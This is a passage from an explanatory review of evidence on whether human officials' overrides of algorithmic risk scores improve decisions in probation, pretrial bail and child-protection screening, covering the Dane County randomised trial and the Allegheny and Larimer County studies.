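The drop to 0.51 is large, but it is weak evidence about officers' judgement, because officers put 93% of the people with a sex-offence override in the highest level. When nearly everyone is in the same level, the level can't separate people who are arrested again from people who are not. The discretionary overrides are a better test of individual judgement, and the drop was smaller for those.

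People whom officers moved up were also arrested less often than their new level implied. Grouped by original level, their arrest rates were 7% at low, 19% at low/moderate and 28% at moderate. Grouped by new level, the rate was 17% at both moderate and high.

Closer supervision might explain this, if it prevented crimes that officers had correctly predicted. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the arrest rate for everyone with an override was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would match whether or not supervision prevented crimes.

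An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, cited by Cohen and colleagues, offers better evidence. It found that people with overrides were arrested about as often as others with the same original risk level. Either the officers did not pick out riskier people, or closer supervision happened to offset the extra risk. The first explanation is simpler, but the study cannot rule out the second.

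The officers' written reasons also point to the first explanation. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool already measures, such as substance abuse and criminal history. Judges in New York made the same mistake of counting a fact twice. Some other overrides involved no prediction. Officers raised some people's level because location monitoring or collecting fines would take more of their time, so it is unfair to criticize those decisions for reducing predictive accuracy.

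Researchers in Canada found a similar loss of accuracy with the Level of Service tools, which assess both a person's risk and their needs. In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that overrides raised the risk level far more often than they lowered it and made the tool less accurate, especially for people convicted of sex offences. Accuracy fell for every measure of reoffending they used, according to Cohen and colleagues' summary. This matters because an officer who raises the risk level of someone convicted of a sex offence may be worried about a new sexual offence, which a count of all arrests would hardly reflect.

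*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) reports the same pattern in a larger sample of 40,539 people whom staff assessed with the Ontario version of the tool. Staff overrode the result in 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original levels.

Overrides can reduce accuracy even when most of them lower the risk level, so excessive caution isn't the whole problem. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), Guay and Parent studied 3,646 people in Canada, of whom 237 had an override. Staff lowered the level for 144 and raised it for 93, yet Cohen and colleagues report that accuracy fell in this group too. The size of the loss varies between places. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also cite,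 the fall was too small to be statistically significant.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on parole in Georgia, reports a more favourable result. It examines whether overrides reduce arrests, rather than whether they improve prediction. Georgia's tool gives people on parole a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The analysis covers 8,352 people released on parole between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9).

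Within three years, police arrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the tool, 55% of those whose officers chose closer supervision than it recommended, and 63% of those whose officers chose lighter supervision. After adjusting for differences between the groups, closer supervision was associated with an arrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lighter supervision made no statistically significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion can reduce crime when they choose closer supervision, and can save resources without increasing crime when they choose lighter supervision.

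The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Assamidanov and Powell say that officers were assigned to people on parole at random, which would let them compare the caseloads of officers who override often with those of officers who rarely do. But their main analysis compares people who had an override with people who did not, and officers chose who was in each group.

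Assamidanov and Powell argue that any bias works against their finding, because officers chose closer supervision for people with more violent records, who should be more likely to reoffend. Those people did have more arrests for violent offences, but they were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, drug offences and property offences. They may therefore have been less likely to face a new arrest of any kind, even without closer supervision. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated effect from 8 points to 6, and unrecorded differences could account for some of the remaining 6.

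Even if closer supervision prevented arrests, the officers may not have chosen the right people for it. If it lowered everyone's chance of arrest by 6 percentage points, officers who picked people at random would get the same result as officers with excellent judgement. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem in bail by holding the release rate fixed. A comparable test in Georgia would hold the number of closely supervised people fixed, select them by the tool's scores in some caseloads and by officers' judgement in others, and compare total arrests.

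## Does showing a score to judges improve their decisions?

In the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges the score and recommendation changed some of their decisions but did not make those decisions measurably more accurate. Angelova and colleagues could not test this effect because all the judges in their study had the tool. Their data show how the judges compared with the tool, but not how the same judges would have decided without it.

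### How the trial worked

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated PSA scores for all eligible defendants in custody but supplied them at only half of the hearings. A court employee numbered each case as it entered the system, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them for even-numbered cases, and decided odd-numbered cases without one. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only that employee knew which numbers were coming next.

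The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had access to the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving the printout to everyone at the hearing, including any effect on the lawyers' arguments.

The detailed analyses published so far cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months. They include only each person's first hearing and one year of follow-up. The commissioner had the printout in 948 of these cases and decided the other 943 without it.

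### How the printout changed decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioner's choice of a signature bond or cash bail with the PSA-based recommendation in both groups. The agreement rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Cases | Agreement without printout | Agreement with printout |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
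| Tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases without the printout and in 24.5% with it. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. In both groups, the recommendation was harsher than the decision in about 70% of the disagreements.

An adherence rate can greatly overstate a tool's influence. The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with a printout, but they matched almost as often when he didn't see its advice. Some of that agreement is coincidence. If he had picked the same number of people for cash bail at random, he would have matched the recommendation in about 57% of cases.

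The printout hardly affected the share of people who received cash bail, which was about 25% in both groups. It made cash bail more common for people the tool rated as risky and less common for the others, and the two changes cancelled out. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less in cases with the printout, a change they describe as strong.

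### How to measure a change in errors that nobody can count

More agreement with a tool is an improvement only if it leads to fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each way of deciding with a formula for its risk, R:

R(ℓ) = share of cases that are false negatives + ℓ × share of cases that are false positives.

For new arrests, a false negative is a signature bond followed by an arrest, and a false positive is needless cash bail. The weight ℓ is how much a false positive counts relative to a false negative. When ℓ is 1, R is the misclassification rate, or the share of decisions that are wrong. When ℓ is 2, one needless cash bail counts as much as two signature bonds followed by an arrest.

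Because of selective labels, researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives. Imai and colleagues give these numbers for new arrests:

| Decision and outcome | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
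| Total | 943 | 948 |

Without the printout, the misclassification rate could be anywhere from 22.4%, if everyone given cash bail would have been arrested if released on a signature bond, to 47.6%, if none of them would have been. With the printout, it could be anywhere from 21.3% to 46.9%.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between these two unknown rates. Let s be the share of defendants who would stay free of arrest on a signature bond, which random assignment should make about the same in both groups. Each of these defendants either received a signature bond, and is in the second row of the table, or received cash bail, and is a false positive. The share of false positives is therefore s − 52.4% without the printout and s − 53.1% with it, an estimated fall of 0.7 percentage points.

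False negatives fell by 1.1 points. Adding this to the change in false positives before rounding gives a 1.7-point fall in the misclassification rate. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, because the 95% confidence interval from the raw counts runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of more than 5.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the defendants' recorded characteristics. They also found no statistically significant change in misclassification, false negatives or false positives. The trial is good evidence against a very large gain in accuracy, but it could have missed a gain of two or three points, which would matter in a busy court.

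They also checked whether the printout helped the commissioner choose when to depart from the recommendation. For example, among people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, they compared how many received a signature bond and then stayed free of arrest, with and without the printout. The results were similar to the overall ones, with no clear sign that seeing the advice made his overrides more accurate.

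### Could the trial have missed an effect?

The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the commissioner has seen a recommendation. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing where the defendant was told. The official deciding the case of a man with three pending cases and a missed court date called it a close call, ordered a signature bond and said he was going along with the assessment. If such remarks were common, the trial would measure their effect on defendants along with the effect of better or worse decisions. One such hearing doesn't invalidate the trial, though, and a remark may have little effect on what a defendant does months later.

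The method also assumes that a printout in one case does not affect decisions in others. A commissioner who sees the tool's nine factors at half of his hearings may start looking for them at the rest. His decisions without a printout would then become more like his decisions with one, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests partly to make this assumption more credible. This prevents a commissioner's memory of someone's earlier printout from influencing a later decision about the same person, but he could still apply general lessons from other people's printouts.

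They acknowledge that their measure of accuracy is also limited, because it considers only what a person would do if released on a signature bond. Suppose a man would be arrested again whether he was released on a signature bond or after paying cash bail. The measure counts cash bail as the correct decision for him, although it would not prevent the new arrest.

### Why the tool alone did worse

The tool did not set bail automatically for any group in the trial, so researchers can only calculate bounds on how it would have performed alone. Cases in which the commissioner and the tool agree do not affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. When the commissioner did not see the printout, he and the tool disagreed in 284 cases. The records show who was right in the 195 of these where the tool recommended cash bail and he chose a signature bond, but not in the other 89,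 where he required cash bail against the tool's advice.

Suppose police rearrested 70 of the 195. The tool would have been right about those 70 and wrong about the other 125, making 55 more errors than the commissioner. In the remaining 89 cases, it could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors to 89 more. Over all 943 cases, the tool would have made between 34 fewer errors than the commissioner and 144 more, a range of about 19 percentage points in the error rate.

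Using the cases with the printout narrows this range to a width of about 15 points or less. These cases include similar defendants, but the commissioner required cash bail against the tool's advice in only 70 of the 948.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless cash bail) than the commissioner. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. The overall result depends on the outcome measured and on the weight given to a false positive. In the October 2024 version of the paper, the tool alone had a significantly higher misclassification rate for missed hearings and violent arrests. For new arrests of any kind, the commissioner was clearly better only if a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. Below that weight, neither was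 clearly better. The tool alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

Much of the tool's disadvantage comes from its threshold. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in 25%. When both kinds of error count equally, requiring cash bail reduces expected errors only if the person is more likely than not to be arrested again on a signature bond. Only about 29% of the people who received signature bonds were. A rule that requires cash bail more often will therefore tend to do badly on this measure, even if it ranks people well by risk. Imai and colleagues, using a different method on the same trial, also concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a court puts great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

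Ben-Michael and colleagues then replaced the PSA with Llama 3, a large language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release for each person. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner and produced substantially more false positives, overall and in every group they examined by race and sex. The test used one prompt and an old model, which received neither the police affidavit nor the lawyers' arguments. Newer models are much more capable, so the result can't show how a current model with the full case file would perform.

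### When to show or follow the advice

A tool that doesn't help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the trial data for the best rule, based only on the three PSA scores, for when to show the commissioner the PSA. They also searched for the best rule for when he should follow its recommendation. This second rule was cautious, replacing the commissioner's decision with the tool's only if that would reduce errors even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes.

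Both searches gave similar answers. The commissioner should see or follow the recommendation only when the scores for missed hearings and new arrests are both relatively high and the person has the violence flag. Otherwise, he should rely on his own judgement.

The expected gains are too small to give a court much reason to reorganise its hearings. Showing the PSA only in the selected cases would lower the misclassification rate by 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. Following the recommendation only in the selected cases would improve the worst-case result by 0.4 points.

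The rules partly match Rambachan's finding that an algorithm should replace some New York judges' decisions only for the safest and riskiest defendants. They could not match it fully, because the search considered only rules in which a higher score could make following the tool more appropriate or less appropriate, but not both. This excluded any rule to follow the tool for the lowest and highest scores and ignore it in between.

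### The final results

These accuracy results all come from interim data covering around 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method. Danser and colleagues report the final outcomes, based on all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. They show whether the printout changed what happened to defendants, but do not give new misclassification rates.

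The printout again shifted decisions modestly toward the recommendations. The shift was clearest among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest. With the printout, 45% of them received a signature bond, compared with 58% without it. Most of the others who would have received one were instead given cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%, while the share given higher bail hardly changed.

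These decisions made no detectable difference to outcomes, which the county had hoped the printout would improve. In the group with the printout, 28% of people were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. Violent arrests, missed hearings and days spent in jail before the case ended did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The difference could look smaller than it really was if the commissioner kept the most unreliable high scorers in jail. But he gave signature bonds to about three-quarters of defendants in the interim data, so this distortion should be smaller than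 in a court that jails most people with high scores.

Their other explanation is that bail decisions rarely affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the decision. If the printout changed 5.6% of decisions, as in the interim data, and 5% of those people responded, the outcome would change for about 3 people in 1,000. No trial of this size could detect that. Better advice would not help much either, because the bail decision has little effect on arrests or court attendance.

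Bail decisions would still matter under the second explanation, because needless cash bail costs people money and may keep them in jail, even if it has no effect on crime. A tool could therefore be useful by reducing jail time, but the trial found no reduction.

Dane County planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, without waiting for the study's final results. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced the change two weeks earlier. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final findings in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

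### Early effects that faded

Studies of other courts suggest that even a clear change in judges' behaviour may not last. Kentucky made its risk tool compulsory in 2011, in the same reform that added the recommendation Albright studied. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, as The Intercept (2020) reported. More than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

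The American Constitution Society brief concludes that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended less of it for many defendants. Money bail keeps people in jail only if they don't pay it. If judges drop the requirement mostly for people who would have paid, more defendants are released without money bail, but the number in jail stays the same.

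In Virginia, judges use a risk tool at sentencing to identify people who could avoid prison or jail. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that this tool's effect also shrank over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed the tool consistently, there would have been shorter sentences, less incarceration and slightly more reoffending. The estimate assumes that people in custody were no riskier than released people with the same score.

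*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found an even shorter-lived effect in Travis County, Texas. The county introduced its risk assessment policy all at once, so the study could compare defendants on either side of the start date, a method called regression discontinuity. Other influences, such as crime rates and the mix of defendants, usually change gradually, so a sudden jump on the start date probably comes from the policy.

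Sloan and colleagues found that bonds without a money payment became 6.5% more common and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, so if 40% of defendants had been detained before, an 8.5% fall would bring that down to 36.6%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months. The study was first released as a working paper in 2018, so the policy is older than the publication date suggests.

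Results from only the first weeks after a tool is introduced could therefore make a temporary reaction look like a permanent improvement. Judges may pay attention to a new procedure, or to the people promoting it, and then return to their old habits. In Kentucky and Texas the changes were towards release, so fear of blame could also have weakened them over time. The studies don't show which explanation is right.

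### Why before-and-after studies look more favourable

The broadest evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies. Its results are more encouraging than those of the Dane County trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that using risk tools was associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool. If 40 of 100 people were incarcerated without the tool, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower those odds to 0.42, which corresponds to about 30 people in 100. An odds ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

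But Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall. Most such studies compare results before and after a tool's introduction, or compare places with and without one, so other reforms made at the same time can distort the results.

Shortly before and during the PSA trial, Dane County shortened the time from arrest to first hearing, reduced drug testing, sent more text-message reminders of court dates and issued more citations in place of arrests, according to Greiner and colleagues. If court attendance had improved over those years, a researcher comparing attendance before and after the PSA was introduced could have credited it with the effect of the reminders. The trial avoided this mistake because the reforms applied to defendants in both groups.

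### Better predictions, different decisions

Experiments with volunteers help explain why a score can improve predictions without improving decisions. Volunteers typically read short descriptions of defendants and estimate their risk, so researchers can see their predictions directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who received a tool's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the tool. They also cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

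In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen found that showing people a risk score can change how much weight they give to risk when they make a decision. Suppose a volunteer thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court, when the true figure is 30%, and would detain anyone above 35%. After seeing the score, she corrects her estimate to 30%. But seeing a number also makes risk seem more important to her compared with the harm of detention, so she lowers her cut-off to 25% and still detains him.

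In Dane County, the overall rate of cash bail stayed the same, so the printout did not make the commissioner harsher in general. But his decisions followed the scores more closely, with more cash bail for high scorers and less for low scorers. He may have been predicting better or giving more weight to risk, and the trial can't show which. Volunteers in experiments face no voters, victims or newspapers, so these experiments are better evidence of how a score can affect people's thinking than of how large the effect is in court.

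### How the two main court studies can both be right

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than a tool, but in Dane County the tool alone did worse than the commissioner. The studies used different tests, so both results could be true of the same judge and tool.

In a hypothetical court, 1,000 people await trial, and 261 of them would be arrested again if released. The judge detains 250. The tool ranks people by risk slightly more accurately than she does, but following its rulebook would mean detaining 360.

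| Who decides | Detained | Released and arrested | Detained needlessly | Total errors | Arrest rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 171 | 160 | 331 | 22.8% |
| Tool's ranking at the judge's release rate | 250 | 161 | 150 | 311 | 21.5% |
| Tool's recommendation at its own threshold | 360 | 128 | 227 | 355 | 20.0% |

Angelova and colleagues compare the judge with the tool's ranking at the judge's own release rate, and the tool does better by 1.3 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the tool's recommendations at the tool's own threshold, and the judge makes 24 fewer errors when both types of error are weighted equally. The tool identifies risky people better than the judge does, but its rules recommend detaining too many of them.

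The gap between thresholds was much larger in Dane County than in the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, following every recommendation would have raised the share of people with cash bail from about 25% to 36%. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and the judges detained 17%, so following every recommendation would hardly have changed the number in jail.

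The two tools may also have differed in quality. If Danser and colleagues are right that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, it would have been easier to outperform there, even at an equal rate of cash bail.

The decision-makers also differed. One commissioner heard most of the Dane County cases, while Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, about 10% of whom did better than the tool. The commissioner might resemble that minority. His hearings were also fuller than those in the other city, so he may have had better private information.

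Finally, the studies examined different decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied release and detention, while the Dane County analysis covered signature bonds and cash bail. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home. A tool could be good at identifying who should stay in jail but a poor guide to who should be given cash bail.

Researchers could use the Dane County data to test how much the threshold matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can bound the errors of any rule that researchers can apply to the recorded facts, as the test of Llama 3 showed. Researchers could rank the defendants by PSA score, assign cash bail to the riskiest 25% and compare the result with the commissioner's decisions. If the PSA still did worse than the commissioner, its threshold could not be the whole explanation. If it did better, the county could keep the scores and change the rulebook.

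## What do overrides do in child protection?

Child-protection workers seem to use their discretion better than most judges do, although the studies of these workers address different questions from the court studies. In the United States, agencies handle about four million hotline calls a year reporting suspected abuse or neglect. Workers read the allegation, look up the family's history and decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. If they don't investigate when a child is in danger, the abuse may continue, but investigating a safe family puts it through an intrusive visit and uses time that another child needed. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that most first-time confirmed victims in California had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

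Missing outcomes are less of a problem in child protection than in bail. A child whom the agency doesn't investigate still goes to hospital when injured, so researchers can see what happened after either decision. But, like medical treatment, an investigation may prevent the harm the tool predicted.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the best-known tool of this kind in August 2016. It uses hundreds of items from county records, such as earlier reports, criminal cases and use of public services, but not the allegation itself.

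The first version of the tool had two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the worker saw the highest of these scores. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example in which one child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, a sibling scores 7 and 11, and the worker sees 15. Later versions dropped the second model because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse.

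The tool used to label a case a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal, but a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes a newer arrangement in which investigation is the default for scores of 18 to 20 if the household includes a child under 16, and no investigation is the default for scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The tool makes no recommendation for scores of 13 to 17, so a worker who declines to investigate a family with a score of 16 is not, strictly speaking, overriding it.

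The second version followed in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019), and the 2024 review includes scores from a third version dating back to July 2019. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS), lists the tool as still in use but gives no version number. It also describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", but the model predicts removal, a proxy that depends partly on officials' decisions.

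### When the screen showed the wrong score

A technical fault in the first version of the tool let researchers see what workers do when its scores are wrong. Some database queries returned zeros instead of real values, so workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both these and the scores they had seen.

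They used data from January 2015 to December 2017, the 19 months before the county began using the tool and the 17 months after. They left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports concerning 27,575 child records.

The fault accidentally showed false risk scores to people handling real abuse reports, which no ethics board would let researchers do. Suppose the screen shows a 12 for two families whose correct scores are 12 and 19. A worker who follows only the displayed score will treat them alike. If workers investigate families like the second more often, they must be using other information.

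Workers investigated families more often when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited these homes didn't see the scores. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

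Workers also resisted mistaken warnings, though they were better at finding danger that the score had missed. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory and 43% of those that should not have had the label, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Below the top scores, workers did not clearly resist displayed scores that were too high.

The workers took some account of the tool. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after it was introduced, but they investigated more of the highest-risk families and fewer of those at low and moderate risk. They investigated 71% of cases whose correct score fell in the mandatory band, up from 58% before the tool.

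The result is good evidence that workers can limit the damage from a computing fault. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works, because the main test treats the score the model should have given as the right answer. A worker who overrides a faulty score of 19 because the records suggest a 10 is agreeing with the model's correct score. She may not have noticed an error, since workers still had the original records and those who gave the score little weight could have reached the same decisions by reading them.

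Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because details of the case, such as who the suspected abuser was, had changed since the call. If an investigation revealed those details, the recalculated score could have risen because workers chose to investigate. They would then seem to have spotted an error that did not exist when they made the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the fault did.

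These workers had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with a score on the screen would check the records as carefully. There is some reason to doubt it. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary of interviews that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, some workers felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

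### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county (Larimer County, according to Allegheny's review). The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of the paper.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five people met to discuss new reports. Someone read the allegation aloud. For a randomly chosen half of families, a team member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the tool's score. The team saw a number from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest in the household most prominent, and the matching chance of removal within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. The tool gave no recommendation or reasons. For the other families, the screen showed no score. Families stayed in the same group if someone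 reported them again, so the study compares having the tool throughout with never having it.

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of reports, and the score did not change that share. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to count visits that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
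|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance-related | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), which is just under the 5% threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, although the result for a simple count of visits was borderline (p = 0.10).

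The largest effect was on the worst outcomes. About 1.5% of children without the score were in the top 1% of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6% of those with it. This comparison was not in the original plan either. The trial is the best evidence that a risk score can help protect children, but it needs repeating before other agencies count on a gain of this size.

An early version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but that result depended on a software error. The current estimates still suggest that the gaps narrowed by half or more, though they are too imprecise to rule out no change.

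### How could workers improve without following the score?

Workers with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often than workers without it. In both groups, a family's score was almost unrelated to its chance of being investigated, so the gain must have come from workers choosing better among families with similar scores.

Two results support this. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations, p < 0.1), so these teams seem to have chosen safer children to leave uninvestigated. And investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6% in the group without it.

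Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, which let them pay more attention to the new allegation. When teams had the tool, their notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior" that compare the report with the family's past. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

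A high score can also be a poor reason to investigate, because the tool predicts how likely a child is to be removed, while the team has to decide where a visit would do most good. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the past year, and another visit might achieve little. A visit might help a child with a lower score much more if the child's mother has just moved in with a violent partner.

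For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, teams tried to look up the score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the group without the tool, which suggests that seeing a number mattered. Grimon and Mills still can't rule out that the score worked mainly by reminding teams to think about family history, whatever number appeared.

### Would following the score have done better?

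The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions in the rule's favour, including that any child whom workers investigated but the rule would leave out would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the rule across the realistic range of benefits from an investigation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it only suggests that discretion helped.

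They also considered a milder policy like Allegheny's, under which very high scores lead to an investigation by default. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the difference was about 0.1 standard deviations. A default would therefore have caught many endangered children before teams had the tool, but few once teams could see the score and decide for themselves.

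It is unclear from Allegheny's own results whether defaults help. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that under a later version of the tool, workers investigated many more of the families in the high-risk band, but the chance that an investigated child's family received services fell by 8 percentage points. That could mean the extra investigations were less useful. However, the share receiving services also fell for reports the county must investigate by law, so other policy changes probably played a part.

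### A second Colorado county, and agencies that gave up

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a trial of a similar tool, but disruption from the pandemic and a different method of randomisation left the trial too weak to detect effects on children. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the county teams' conversations and found that workers paid attention to very high or very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When workers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, but they did not object to such tools on principle.

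These studies all come from agencies that kept a tool long enough for researchers to examine it. In the Larimer trial, the tool's developers also supplied the scores and random assignments. Other agencies abandoned their tools. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), a self-published investigation that relies partly on press reports, describes a tool in Illinois that rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. The state dropped it in December 2017, after the deaths of children it had not rated as high risk. Workers could not have fixed that tool's failures by overriding it selectively, because they would have had to reject most of its warnings and find the children it missed without its help.

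The same investigation reports that Oregon stopped using its tool soon after the Associated Press examined the tool's racial patterns. Los Angeles abandoned one tool after a pilot produced 3,829 false positives, but by late 2024 it had decided to adopt a different one permanently. Project Milk Carton's July 2026 instalment reports that a federal programme is offering up to ten grants for predictive tools in child welfare, and that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into Allegheny's tool, open since 2022, has published no findings.

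### Why does the court evidence look worse?

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, a study of pretrial staff, points out the contrast. Judges' overrides can disadvantage Black or older defendants, while child-protection workers' overrides may improve accuracy and reduce racial gaps. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues found that workers narrowed the Black-white gap in investigations from 20% under the tool alone to 9%, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

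One possible reason is that child-protection workers have better private information. The allegation describes what may have just happened to the child, and neither county's tool uses it. The changes in the Larimer notes and the extra injuries that investigators found fit this explanation. The Allegheny study supports it less, because workers could have corrected the faulty scores from the county's records alone. Extra information is also not enough by itself, since it seems to have misled the less accurate judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study.

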